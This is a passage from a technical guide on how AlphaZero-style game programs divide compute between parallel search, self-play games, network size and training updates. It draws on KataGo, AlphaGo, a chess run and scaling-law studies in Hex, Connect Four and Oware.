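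The loss of strength is also uncertain. The serial rating has a 95% interval of 2,774 to 2,873, or about 50 points either way. If the 16-leaf rating is equally uncertain and independent, the 45-point difference between them has a margin of about 70 points and could be zero. From a broader set of tests, Braun estimated a loss of 6.4 ± 4.7 Elo for each doubling of the leaves, which would be about 26 Elo for the four doublings needed to reach 16 leaves. Both results suggest a small loss at 1,000 simulations, but neither measures it precisely.

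At 100 simulations, evaluating 16 leaves per round lowers playing strength by about 235 Elo. One likely reason is the limit on depth, since 100 simulations take only seven rounds, compared with 63 rounds for 1,000. A large share of the search also happens while the tree is nearly empty. The first round has to choose 16 paths before the search has evaluated any replies. Some of those paths lead to poor moves, and a short search has too few simulations left to recover. Braun argues that in a longer search, a serial search would have visited many of the same leaves later anyway.

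The loss is worth accepting if the program uses the time it saves to run more simulations. Braun's 1,000-simulation search with 16 leaves took about a tenth of the time of the serial one, which is roughly how long a serial search of 100 simulations should take. That shorter serial search rated 2,456 against the opponent closest to it in strength and 2,328 against a weaker one, while the parallel search rated 2,778. For about the same waiting time, parallel leaves therefore gained about 320 to 450 Elo, far more than the 45 lost by searching in parallel. This comparison assumes that time grows in proportion to simulations, and the ratings come from matches against different versions of Stockfish's limit, but the gain is too large for either to explain.

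Braun's program also rated higher when the budget and the number of leaves increased together. Against Stockfish limited to 50,000 positions, it rated 2,925 with 1,000 serial simulations and 3,068 with 10,000 simulations run four at a time. Going by the timings above, the larger search would take about twice as long.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, split a single search across 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves, the other processors extended those lines, and the chips searched the last few moves of each line.

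Alpha-beta search saves work by skipping moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the search finds that one move is worth 0.3, then finds a reply that holds a second move to 0.1. The second move cannot be better than the first, so the search skips the remaining replies to it. If separate chips examine both moves at once, the second chip starts without the 0.3 for comparison and may search many replies that a serial search would have skipped.

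Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the chess computer Deep Blue, reported its parallel efficiency (the speed-up divided by the number of chips) in *Deep Blue* (2002).

| Chips | Type of position | Efficiency | Equivalent number of fully used chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Many forcing lines | 30% | 7 |
| 24 | Quiet | 75% | 18 |
| 480 | Many forcing lines | 8% | 38 |
| 480 | Quiet | 12% | 58 |

The figures for 480 chips are estimated from the machine's overall search speed. Twenty times as many chips made the search about five times as fast in positions with forcing lines and three times as fast in quiet ones. Forcing lines were harder to divide because a few branches grew much larger than the rest, leaving some chips without work.

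These percentages are not directly comparable with Braun's results. An alpha-beta search to a fixed depth gives essentially the same answer however many chips it runs on, so poor parallelisation slows the search. An MCTS with a fixed number of simulations finishes much sooner on parallel hardware but may choose a worse move. A fair comparison would give both kinds of search the same time and measure how much stronger each becomes with more hardware.

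Silver, Huang and colleagues made such a comparison in their 2016 tests of AlphaGo, giving every version two seconds per move. In the distributed version, a master machine held the whole tree and chose the paths through it. It sent each leaf to other machines, where GPUs ran the networks and CPUs played fast games to the end. Each search thread in the table runs one simulation at a time through the shared tree.

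| Version | Search threads | Processors | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 Elo, probably because one GPU was too slow for 40 search threads. Moving from a single machine with 8 GPUs to a distributed system with 176 GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs added 250 Elo. In direct games, the distributed version won 77% against the single-machine version, which corresponds to a difference of about 210 Elo. Increasing the number of GPUs from 176 to 280 added only 28 Elo.

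The distributed version of AlphaGo was clearly stronger than the single-machine version, and it beat Fan Hui. But better training soon improved play more than distributing the search had. AlphaGo Zero, running on a single machine with four TPUs, won 100–0 against an earlier version that used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

### Many games or many leaves

For training, running many games side by side with a serial search in each is usually better than parallelizing each search. It fills the batches just as well without making the search targets worse. Each of Braun's actors played 512 games at once, more than enough to fill its batches of up to 320 positions.

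Oren and colleagues tested this choice by training with four particles per search. The program learned more from each position than one trained with serial Gumbel MCTS, but it also ran four times as many simulations. When they cut the number of training positions to a quarter to compensate, the two learned at about the same rate. Searching each position in parallel therefore had no clear advantage over searching more positions, even with a method designed for parallel search.

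Evaluating several leaves of one search in parallel can still be useful in self-play when there are too few games to fill a batch, or when unfinished games are holding up training. This should weaken the search only slightly if the search is long enough. AlphaGo Zero evaluated leaves in batches of eight, and each search still had about 200 rounds in which to use earlier results.

A program that has to choose one move quickly cannot keep its hardware busy by running other games at the same time. Instead, it should search several leaves at once and use the time saved to run more simulations. In Braun's chess tests, searching 16 leaves at a time worked well with 1,000 simulations but badly with 100, so a program with time for only about 100 should search fewer at once, even though part of the chip will sit idle.

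## Dividing the budget between search, games, network and updates

In training, the number of simulations per move determines how many games a fixed set of machines can play. Suppose the budget allows *C* simulations, each move takes *S* of them, and a game lasts *T* moves. Self-play then produces *C*/*S* search targets for training the policy but only *C*/(*ST*) game results for training the value. For example, a 200-move game of Go produces 200 policy targets but only one win or loss.

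Value learning therefore benefits from many games that each take little computation, even if the play isn't very good. As Wu points out, AlphaGo's developers trained a decent value network on games played by a policy network without search. Policy learning needs deeper searches, because a small search mostly returns the probabilities it started with. Wu cites informal tests that suggest the best number of simulations for policy learning in Go is not far from AlphaZero's 800. Any fixed number of simulations is a compromise between playing more games and searching more deeply.

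In smaller games, the best compromise may be far below 800. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, removed search from training altogether. Their network estimates *Q* for every legal move directly, and the training target is

π(*a*) ∝ exp((*Q*(*a*) + β log *P*(*a*)) / (α + β)),

where α controls how widely the target spreads its probability and β how closely it follows the current policy. A target then costs about one forward pass instead of hundreds. On five board games, including 9×9 Go and chess on a 5×5 board, the method learned up to four times as efficiently as existing ones. Full-size Go and chess have much longer games, so search may be harder to do without there.

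### KataGo's mixed search depths

KataGo uses two search sizes. It runs a full search of 600 simulations on a random quarter of moves and a fast search of 100 on the rest. Only the fully searched positions enter the training data. The fast searches run without root noise because they are meant to play good moves with little compute and finish the game.

The average is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations per move. The table shows what a budget of 1.8 million simulations would produce if each game lasted 200 moves, ignoring any simulations kept from one move to the next.

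| Schedule | Game results | Search targets | Simulations per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 on every move | 15 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 225 on every move | 40 | 8,000 | 225 |
| KataGo's mixture | 40 | 2,000 | 600 |

Mixing two search depths produces a third fewer search targets than running 600 simulations on every move, but 2.7 times as many game results for the same computation. After two days of training, Wu raised the two depths to 1,000 and 200. The mixture learned faster than fixed depths of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600, which he tested in separate two-day runs.

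### More from each game, and a network that grows

Learning more from each game also helps relieve the shortage of results. A game of Go ends with a score, which depends on who owns each of the board's 361 points. KataGo's network learns to predict the score and the owner of every point as well as the winner. If a player loses because a group of stones in one corner died, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. The ownership target produces large errors in that corner and small ones elsewhere, so the update can correct the network's misjudgment of that corner.

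KataGo's network also learns to predict the search target for the opponent's next move. Extra targets like this require almost no additional self-play computation, because the actors have to finish the game and search the next move anyway. KataGo's forced simulations and pruned targets also help the network learn its policy.

KataGo also saves computation by starting with a small network. Wu estimates that the computation in a forward pass is proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, which are the features the network computes at each point of the board. The table gives the rating of the strongest network of each size, on a scale where ELF OpenGo's final network is at about zero.

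| Blocks and channels | Replaced or finished on day | Relative cost per pass | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 96 | 0.75 | 1 | −1,276 |
| 10 and 128 | 1.75 | 3 | −850 |
| 15 and 192 | 7.5 | 10 | −329 |
| 20 and 256 | 19 | 24 | +76 |

While one network generated games, a spare GPU trained the next larger network on the same data. The larger network took over once its average loss had caught up. The three smaller networks generated 140 million of the run's 241 million training positions. If every position had taken the same number of forward passes, generating all 241 million with the largest network would have taken about 70% more computation.

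### What KataGo's methods saved

KataGo's main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. Up to 24 of them played games, two tested new networks, and one or two trained the network. The run used 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo. Wu's figure for ELF OpenGo covers only the 13 to 14 days it took to reach its chosen final network, out of a 16-day run. KataGo was also slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with 1,600 simulations per move on each side, a lead of 69 ± 36 Elo.

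To find where the savings came from, Wu removed one method at a time and trained for about two days. The table shows the factor by which the run took longer to reach the same rating without that method.

| Removed | Factor |
|---|---|
| Mixed search depths | 1.37 |
| Forced simulations and pruned targets | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 1.65 |
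| Go-specific inputs and optimisations | 1.55 |

Global pooling feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back into the network's local calculations, so a fight in one corner can affect how the network evaluates another corner.

The factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several methods were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. The table also leaves out the growing network and differences in engineering between the two projects. But multiplying the factors assumes that the methods work independently, which removing them one at a time can't show. The last two rows depend on features of Go and multiply to about 2.6. The other four multiply to about 3.6 and could in principle help in any game.

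### A chess run for $43

Braun's 2026 chess run shows how cheap a carefully divided run has become. Renting a computer with eight consumer GPUs for 2.5 days at $0.72 per hour cost $43.20. In that time, the program played 3.25 million games and ran an estimated 100 billion simulations, based on 209 million stored positions and an assumed average of 500 simulations each.

The $43.20 covers a run with the final settings. It excludes evaluation and all the experiments that led to those settings, and those experiments cost more than the run itself.

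Like KataGo, the program began with short searches and a small network. The number of simulations per move rose in steps from 300 to 600. A network with 14 blocks and 160 channels replaced one with 12 blocks and 128 channels after 240,000 of the run's 408,500 updates. A third, larger network matched the second but did not clearly surpass it in the time available.

Deciding when to switch to a larger network proved harder than expected. Braun first compared training losses, and his system promoted a network about 270 Elo weaker than the one it replaced. The new network's loss was lower partly because it had received extra updates on the same stored positions. He then required a larger network to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches against the current one before it could replace it.

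### Why mixed depths did not suit chess

Braun tried KataGo's mixture of long and short searches in chess, with 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the others. The short searches used 42.9% of the simulations, although their positions did not become main training examples. For the same computation, the mixture produced 2.3 times as many games as 600 simulations on every move, but only 57% as many search targets.

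That exchange is less attractive in chess because game results were not scarce. Games in the final run averaged about 104 moves, counting each player's moves separately, while full-size games of Go often exceed 200, so a chess result takes roughly half as many searches to produce. Chess results also tend to be easier to predict from the position, and the network was already learning to predict them.

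Mixing fast and full searches also left the GPUs partly idle. In a test with 512 simultaneous games, the fast searches finished first, and the roughly 128 full searches that remained filled only 86 of the 320 places in each batch. Evaluating four leaves per search at once raised the average batch to about 268 and throughput by about 20%, but each search then had less information when choosing leaves.

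Braun went back to searching every recorded move to the same depth. He argued against the mixture from this accounting and the batching problem, which don't show how much weaker the program would have been with it. In a chess variant with longer games or less predictable results, the mixture might still be worthwhile.

### Accurate targets that taught less

A more selective approach is to search each position only as deeply as it needs. Braun first considered stopping a search once its leading move had received most of the simulations. A simple threshold like this would have stopped many searches too early in positions with a moderately clear favourite move and a serious rival, which often gained the most from further search.

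He then trained an extra network output to predict how far a short search's result would be from a very deep search's. The program used these predictions to move simulations from easy positions to contested ones. It used 3.3% fewer simulations than a uniform schedule, and its search targets were about as close to the deep search's results as those from uniform search with 18% more simulations. But the programs trained this way were about 60 to 100 Elo weaker than comparable ones trained with uniform search.

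One explanation Braun offers is that a target can be accurate without teaching anything. Before the network turns its scores for the moves into probabilities, the gradient of the policy loss for each score is

*p*(*a*) − π(*a*),

which is zero when the policy already matches the target. Suppose the policy gives the best move in a position 0.90, and searches of 75 and 10,000 simulations both return 0.90. The short search is perfectly accurate, and the network learns nothing from it.

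In another position, the policy gives a strong sacrifice a probability of 0.05. A search of 75 simulations leaves it at 0.05, but 10,000 simulations raise it to 0.80. If the program wrongly predicts that 75 simulations are enough, training will teach the network to keep giving the sacrifice a low probability. In Braun's runs, almost 9% of positions got only an eighth of the usual search, and their targets counted as much in training as those from full searches. He did not test whether giving the targets from shorter searches less weight would have solved the problem.

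### Saved simulations that saved little time

Finally, Braun tried a learned rule that monitored each search and stopped it when more simulations seemed unnecessary. Its most aggressive setting skipped about 14% of the simulations but shortened the cycle from one network to the next by only about 3%. Any effect on strength was too small to measure, with standard errors of about 10 Elo.

The saving was small because half the actors kept playing while the learner updated the network. In a hypothetical example, the learner takes 100 seconds for its updates, and the actors take 104 seconds to supply positions for the next block. Skipping 14% of the simulations lets the actors finish in 89 seconds, but the learner still takes 100, so the cycle is only 4 seconds shorter.

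In that example, it would be better to keep the actors' simulations and get targets from deeper search. The choice is harder on shared GPUs, because every simulation also takes capacity away from the learner. In both cases, a developer needs to time the whole cycle before reducing the number of simulations.

Saving simulations by recognising repeated positions worked no better. Braun cached the network's evaluations so that other searches could reuse them, but fewer than 1% of lookups matched a cached evaluation. Game play was slightly faster with the cache turned off.

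### How often to reuse a position

Since play takes most of the computation, learning from each position several times looks like an easy saving. If the learner uses each position *k* times, a training example costs the equivalent of

*S*/*k* + 3

forward passes, where the 3 is for the update itself. With 600 simulations, the cost falls from 603 passes when *k* is 1 to 153 when *k* is 4, and to 78 when *k* is 8.

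A network trained repeatedly on the same examples eventually memorises them, especially the game results. The table shows how often three runs trained on each position and each result. AlphaGo Zero's figures for positions assume 200 moves per game.

| Run | Stored positions per game | Uses per position | Uses per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 200 | 1.5 | 290 |
| KataGo | 57 | 4.0 | 230 |
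| Braun's chess run | 64 | 4.0 | 260 |

KataGo used each position more than twice as often as AlphaGo Zero, but each game's result slightly less often, because it stored far fewer positions per game. Mixing search depths therefore made it safer to reuse the search targets, which take a lot of computation to produce. A developer who stores every move of a long game and uses each position four times would show the network that game's result about 800 times.

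Braun compared reuse ratios of 4, 6.25 and 8 in runs of about 90 minutes and found similar strength. The learner made twice as many updates per new position at a ratio of 8 as at 4, so the extra updates apparently added little. He chose 4 to keep the data fresher. These runs were short compared with a 60-hour run, and harm from memorisation could take longer to appear.

The learner also has to publish its updates before the actors can use them. Publishing every 100 updates kept Braun's actors more current, but the system spent too much time exporting, checking and loading networks, so he settled on publishing every 500.

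### Searching old positions again

Actors can also search stored positions again with the latest network, as in MuZero Reanalyze, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The learner used the new search results as policy targets in 80% of updates. It drew 2.0 samples per position, compared with 0.1 in ordinary MuZero, so the program learned much more from each stored game.

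A new search does not change the result of an old game, so MuZero Reanalyze calculates a new value target from the rewards over the next five steps plus a recent network's estimate of the value after those steps. It also reduces the weight of the value loss to a quarter to limit overfitting.

In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), some actors search stored positions while others play new games. Changing the proportion adapts the system to any supply of new data without changing the learner. If all the actors search stored positions, the system can learn entirely from recorded games.

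This is more worthwhile when new data take more resources to obtain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for tasks where interaction is resource-intensive or only recorded data exist. In chess and Go, applying the rules takes almost no computation, so searching an old position takes about as much computation as searching a new one. The new position also adds variety to the data and, eventually, a new game result. Braun built a version for chess but dropped it when he redesigned the replay buffer, without measuring whether it helped.

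Reanalysis has the advantage of being easier to parallelize than playing a new game. The moves of a game must come one after another, but actors can search any number of stored positions at once. With enough machines, they could refresh a whole buffer in about the time of a single search.

### Starting from instructive positions

Ordinary self-play uses much of its computation on positions the program already handles well. Starting some games from selected later positions avoids some of this computation. These games are also shorter, so the same number of simulations produces more game results.

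The choice of starting positions affects how strong a self-play program becomes. Tsai and colleagues compared their regret-guided method, which favours positions the program misjudged, with Go-Exploit, an earlier method that picks stored positions at random. Go-Exploit helped early in training but finished about level with ordinary AlphaZero, while the regret-guided program finished at least 70 Elo ahead of AlphaZero in each of the three games. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a program can learn from almost any position early in training but rarely encounters positions it misjudges once it is strong.

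To find those rare positions, the program trains an extra output that ranks positions by how badly it is likely to have misjudged them. It can then pick candidates from the search tree as well as from the games it played. Half of its games start from a small store of the worst cases, and the rest start from the normal opening position.

These comparisons used equal numbers of training positions, not equal computing time. The extra outputs made each round of training 25% slower with the small network in the main experiments, so part of the gain came from extra computing time. The slowdown was only about 3% with a 15-block network.

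The larger network had already trained for about 1,060 GPU-hours and won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After roughly 100 more GPU-hours, it won 78.2% with regret-guided training, but still about 70% with ordinary AlphaZero training or random restarts.

The misjudgements in the store also shrank, with average regret in 9×9 Go falling from 0.655 when a position entered to 0.296 when it left. Some of that decline would have happened without learning, because the store selects positions partly for unusually surprising results, and a second game from the same position is usually less surprising. The higher win rate is better evidence that the program learned from these positions.

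For his own restarts, Braun selected positions in which two or three moves had received 85% of the simulations and neither side was clearly winning. He did not measure how much the restarts added.

Restarts can also direct training at a particular weakness. In a blog post for Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, Wu describes training KataGo for a week on a single Go problem from 1713, on which earlier programs had failed almost completely. He first started half the games from the problem, but these games were short and contributed too few positions, so he raised their share to about 70%. The rest were ordinary games, meant to preserve the program's general strength. KataGo found most of the surprising moves that human experts had discovered and suggested a few new ones, although some of its evaluations remained unreliable.

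### Signs of a bad division

Idle accelerators are often the easiest fault to see. Batches go out partly empty, or the GPUs pause while the CPUs work at full capacity. Braun used a computer restricted to 24 processor cores, where additional GPUs would also have sat idle. Making the code that prepares and submits batches more efficient raised search throughput from 215,000 to 496,000 simulations per second.

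A GPU can sit idle between batches even when every batch is full. When Braun reduced the number of actors per GPU from four to two, batches stayed full but throughput fell by 39%, because the CPUs no longer prepared the next batch while the GPU evaluated the last one. Running more games at once fills half-empty batches, but closing the gaps between full batches requires more actors or faster CPU code.

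If the learner repeatedly stops to wait for new positions, self-play is producing them too slowly. A developer can give the actors more machines, shorten the searches or use a smaller network, especially early in the run. Raising the reuse ratio also ends the wait, but it is a good remedy only if the network's error on new games does not rise. If many positions instead leave the buffer before the learner has used them, the actors can run deeper searches.

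When the actors and learner share GPUs, running more actors during updates can slow the learner so much that the whole cycle gets barely any shorter. Braun's learner processed 25,300 examples per second with all 32 actors paused, 17,100 with half of them playing and 9,200 with all of them playing. The estimated cycle length was 113 seconds with half playing and 111 seconds with all playing, so he kept half the actors active during updates.

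Search targets that copy the policy are harder to spot, because the training loss can look excellent. In that case, the average difference between the search target and the policy before the search is very small. A small difference could mean that the searches are too shallow, or that the network already knows the right moves. To tell which, a developer can search a few hundred stored positions much more deeply. In Braun's chess tests, searches of 600 simulations chose the same best move as searches of 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions, so the network could still learn from deeper search.

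If the results of deep searches differ from the policy but those of the training searches do not, the training searches need more simulations. The learner can also sample positions more often when the search changed the policy a lot. Braun sampled 70% of examples with a preference for such positions and the other 30% uniformly, since a large change can also come from a noisy search or an outdated target. In the Jane Street post, Wu reports a mild improvement from a similar preference.

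Cutting endgames from the data does damage out of proportion to the number of positions removed. In an earlier version of his system, Braun excluded positions late in long games from the main policy training and searched them less deeply, to keep a few very long endings from dominating the buffer. The network then got little training in turning an advantage into a win. More games reached the maximum length without a result, and the program used the value from a shallow search instead.

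At the worst point, only about one move in seven was ineligible for training, but 27–32% of games reached the length limit, and 36–38% of new training positions had an estimated result instead of a real one. Those poor estimates made the network worse at finishing games, which produced more unfinished games. A rising share of games that reach the limit is therefore an early warning of this problem, particularly if the program is often winning when they stop.

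Braun restored full searches and training in endgames, and added a full search of the final position whenever a game reached the limit. The program began converting its advantages again, but he had changed several other settings at the same time. KataGo also saves computation on decided games, but less drastically. Once one side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five moves, KataGo gradually reduces the search depth and stores fewer of the positions. It still plays every game to the end and keeps at least a tenth of those positions, so the training data continues to include the ends of won games.

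## How much strength a given amount of compute buys

A developer who divides a compute budget well may still not know how much stronger the player would become with twice as many machines. The direct way to find out is to train many programs with different budgets and play them against each other. That would take too much hardware for full-size Go or chess, so most of the evidence comes from smaller games.

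### Hex on boards of different sizes

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so it provides problems ranging from trivial to hard. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 GPU-hours in total, and recorded the best rating reached with each amount of training compute.

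On every board, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, until it levelled off near perfect play. That is 150 Elo per doubling, or an expected score of 70% against an opponent trained with half the compute. Jones gives a rougher rule, that a player with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of the games, and explains it with a toy model. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has the highest number two-thirds of the time.

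The compute needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step in board size, which compounds to a factor of about 118,000 (7^6) over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9. By the same figures, a program with just enough compute for perfect play on one board would fall about 420 Elo short of perfect play on the next size up. Because the growth was regular, Jones could predict results on the larger boards from experiments on the smaller ones, which needed much less compute.

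### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, asked the same question about two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and they end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Pentago has up to 288 moves per position and Connect Four at most seven, but Connect Four games last longer.

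All the networks had the same number of layers, with 4 to 256 units per layer, and every search used 300 simulations. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run six times, then rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players using matches between players of the same game.

They describe the results with a playing strength γ, defined so that a player's Elo rating is 400 log₁₀ γ. If γ grows as a power of the training compute *C*, then

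γ ∝ *C*^α, and Elo = 400 α log₁₀ *C* + constant.

A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore means that playing strength grows as a power of compute. The exponent α was 0.55 in both games and 0.37 in a third, Oware, in which players move seeds between pits and capture them. The Oware figure is less certain because the larger networks did not train properly.

| | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago | Oware |
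|---|---|---|---|
| Elo gained from 10 times the compute | 500 | 220 | 150 |
| Expected score with twice the compute | 70% | 59% | 56% |
| Extra compute needed for 400 Elo | 6 times | 66 times | 500 times |

Because the exponents differ, a 400-point lead takes six times the compute at the Hex rate and 66 times at the Connect Four rate (last row). Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but they suggest that it may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made his larger networks deeper as well as wider. They also left most training settings at their defaults and warn that tuning could change the exponents.

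### The best network size for a budget

On a fixed budget, a larger network can play fewer games, but a smaller one stops improving at a lower strength, however long it trains. In Connect Four, the strength at which training stopped helping grew with the number of weights *N* as *N*^0.88. The best strength for a given training budget grew as *C*^0.55. If the best network for each budget follows both laws, then

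*N*^0.88 ∝ *C*^0.55, so *N* ∝ *C*^(0.55/0.88) ≈ *C*^0.62.

The sizes of the best networks in the experiments matched this prediction well. With ten times the compute, the best network has about 4.2 times as many weights. The compute for a forward pass in a fully connected network is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the network can also train on about 2.4 times as many positions.

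A developer should therefore stop training a network well before it stops improving, because the last part of a long run produces small gains and a larger network would have gained more from the same compute. Larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions.

Neumann and Gros compared their trend with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, whose networks are far smaller than it predicts. If the trend applied to them, networks with up to 100 times as many weights would have produced stronger players for the same training compute. Neumann and Gros point to the long, nearly flat ends of the published training curves as possible evidence that the networks were too small.

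They also caution that Go, chess and shogi are much larger games and that AlphaZero's networks are convolutional. The use of convolutional networks may be enough to invalidate the claim. AlphaGo Zero's network applies each weight at all 361 points of the board, so a pass takes several hundred times as much computation as a pass through a fully connected network with the same number of weights. The trend is based on the number of weights. If the computation per pass is what matters, AlphaGo Zero's network may not have been too small. The exponents from Oware also predict a much smaller shortfall.

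The best network for training may not be the best one to play with. Neumann and Gros compared fully trained Connect Four players that had equal compute per move, so the larger networks ran fewer simulations. Strength rose with network size at first, but the largest networks were weaker than that trend predicted. When players had less compute per move, this shortfall began at smaller network sizes. A program that must move quickly may therefore do better with a smaller network.

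### How often positions occur

Nobody has fully explained why strength follows these power laws. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) tried to explain them by how often each position occurs in self-play. Zipf's law, best known for describing word frequencies, holds when the *n*th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*^α.

A branching game tree produces something close to this law. Suppose every position has *b* legal moves, players choose at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After *d* moves there are *b*^*d* possible positions, and each appears on average in one game out of *b*^*d*. These positions rank around *b*^*d* in frequency, so frequency falls roughly as 1/rank. In the games that AlphaZero programs played during training, the exponent α was between 0.8 and 1.0.

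The connection to network size comes from a model that Michaud and colleagues proposed for language models. They assume that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of its capacity, so a network twice as large learns twice as many skills. The remaining error comes from the rarer skills the network has not learned and falls as *n*^(1−α), where *n* is the number of skills learned.

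Part of this fits what Neumann and Gros observed in Connect Four. The networks' value estimates became steadily less accurate as positions became rarer. This is surprising because rarer positions tend to come later in the game, when a conventional solver needs exponentially less time to solve them. Larger networks were more accurate, as the model predicts.

Neumann and Gros also changed how often positions occurred by changing the temperature, which controls how random the players' moves are. At low temperatures, the relation between network size and strength changed along with the frequencies, but the quality of the players' move choices did not change. They conclude that the frequencies caused the change in the relation. At the lowest temperatures, though, 75–90% of the positions came from a few repeated games, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

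The formula does not carry over from language to games. With α between 0.8 and 1.0, the exponent 1 − α is zero or positive, which would mean that learning more skills never reduces the error. A position also corresponds only roughly to a skill, since many positions call for the same idea. The experiments make it plausible that position frequencies affect the scaling laws, but developers can't use them to calculate the exponent for a new game.

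### Where larger networks got worse

In Oware and checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros reached higher ratings in Oware by training with different settings, so the fall was not caused by reaching the limit of perfect play.

In both games, pieces leave the board as play goes on. The number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks, so many games pass through the same nearly empty boards. These late positions are among the most common in the training data, but they matter little for playing strength because even a weak search can find the right move when few moves remain.

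In Oware, larger networks evaluated late positions better and early ones worse. The largest network's error on early positions fell at first, then rose towards the end of training, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgot what it had learned about openings. The value of an opening position, as judged by self-play results, shifts as the players improve, while the value of a nearly finished game stays fixed. This is still a hypothesis, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

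In their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros had attributed the failure to the way the program presents Oware positions to the network, as counts of seeds instead of zeros and ones. Large networks also failed on a toy problem with a similar input, but they trained normally when the researchers added AlphaGo Zero's test of each new network against the current one. A developer who sees a larger network doing worse could therefore try adding this test before concluding that larger networks don't help in that game. Chess and Go may avoid the problem because most games end with many pieces or stones still on the board.

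### What search adds during a game

After training, a program can still become stronger by searching more before each move. Braun measured this with the final network from his chess project, which has 6.32 million weights. The ratings come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 with a fixed number of positions per move. Each row uses the opponent closest in strength.

| Simulations per move | Leaves evaluated at once | Elo | Gain |
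|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | – | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 1 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search raised the Elo rating by almost 1,600 points without further training, but half of that gain came from the first 100 simulations. The last 90,000 simulations added 137 points, with a margin of error of about 67.

The deeper searches evaluated more leaves at once, which made them slightly weaker than they would have been if run serially. By Braun's average estimate, the loss would be about 13 Elo for 10,000 simulations and 26 for 100,000. Adding those points back would make the last two gains about 202 and 150 Elo, so parallel search does not explain why the returns diminish. Draws probably explain some of it, because 56 of the 100 games at the deepest setting were drawn, which limits how large a rating difference can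 appear.

A separate test with a frozen network shows the same pattern with less compute. Against one fixed opponent, Braun's program scored 31.8% with 200 simulations, 53.7% with 400 and 74.8% with 1,600. The first doubling added about 158 Elo, and the next two averaged about 82 each.

In Go, the gain from search was even larger. Five seconds of search per move put AlphaGo Zero 2,130 Elo above its network alone. At the speed of its self-play games, five seconds is enough for about 20,000 simulations, so the gain averages roughly 500 Elo per tenfold increase in search, starting from one simulation. Two ratings aren't enough to tell whether the returns diminished along the way as they did in chess.

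The same tournament shows how well a better-trained network can play without search. AlphaGo Zero's network, using a single forward pass per move, rated only 89 Elo below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. That version, which Silver and colleagues rated at 3,144, searched on 176 GPUs and had five seconds per move.

### Trading training compute for search

Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and play-time compute in 9×9 Hex by testing trained networks with searches of different sizes. A player with ten times the training compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the play-time compute to keep the same rating. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single node.

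As a formula, if *T* is the training compute and *s* the compute per move, players of equal strength satisfy

*s* ∝ *T*^(−1.18),

because 10^1.18 is about 15. The total cost of training a player and then using it for *M* moves is *T* + *Ms*. More training raises the first part and lowers the second, so the better choice depends on how many moves the program will play.

Suppose a program's training took 100 billion forward passes and it runs 15,000 simulations per move. Training ten times as long would cost another 900 billion passes, but the program could then reach the same strength with 1,000 simulations and save 14,000 passes on every move. The extra training pays for itself after

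900 billion / 14,000 ≈ 64 million moves.

If the program makes about 50 moves per game, that is roughly 1.3 million games. For a match of a few games, searching longer would take much less compute.

The developer doesn't have to choose between the original training run and one ten times as long. Setting the derivative of *T* + *Ms* to zero shows that the total is smallest when

*T* = 1.18 *Ms*,

or when training takes slightly more compute than all the moves the program will ever play. In the example, a small increase in training already pays after about 5.7 million moves. The table gives the cheapest way to reach the same strength for different amounts of use.

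| Moves to be played | Training, in forward passes | Simulations per move | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.4 billion | 460,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 million | 45 billion | 38,000 | 83 billion |
| 100 million | 370 billion | 3,200 | 690 billion |
| 10 billion | 3.1 trillion | 260 | 5.7 trillion |

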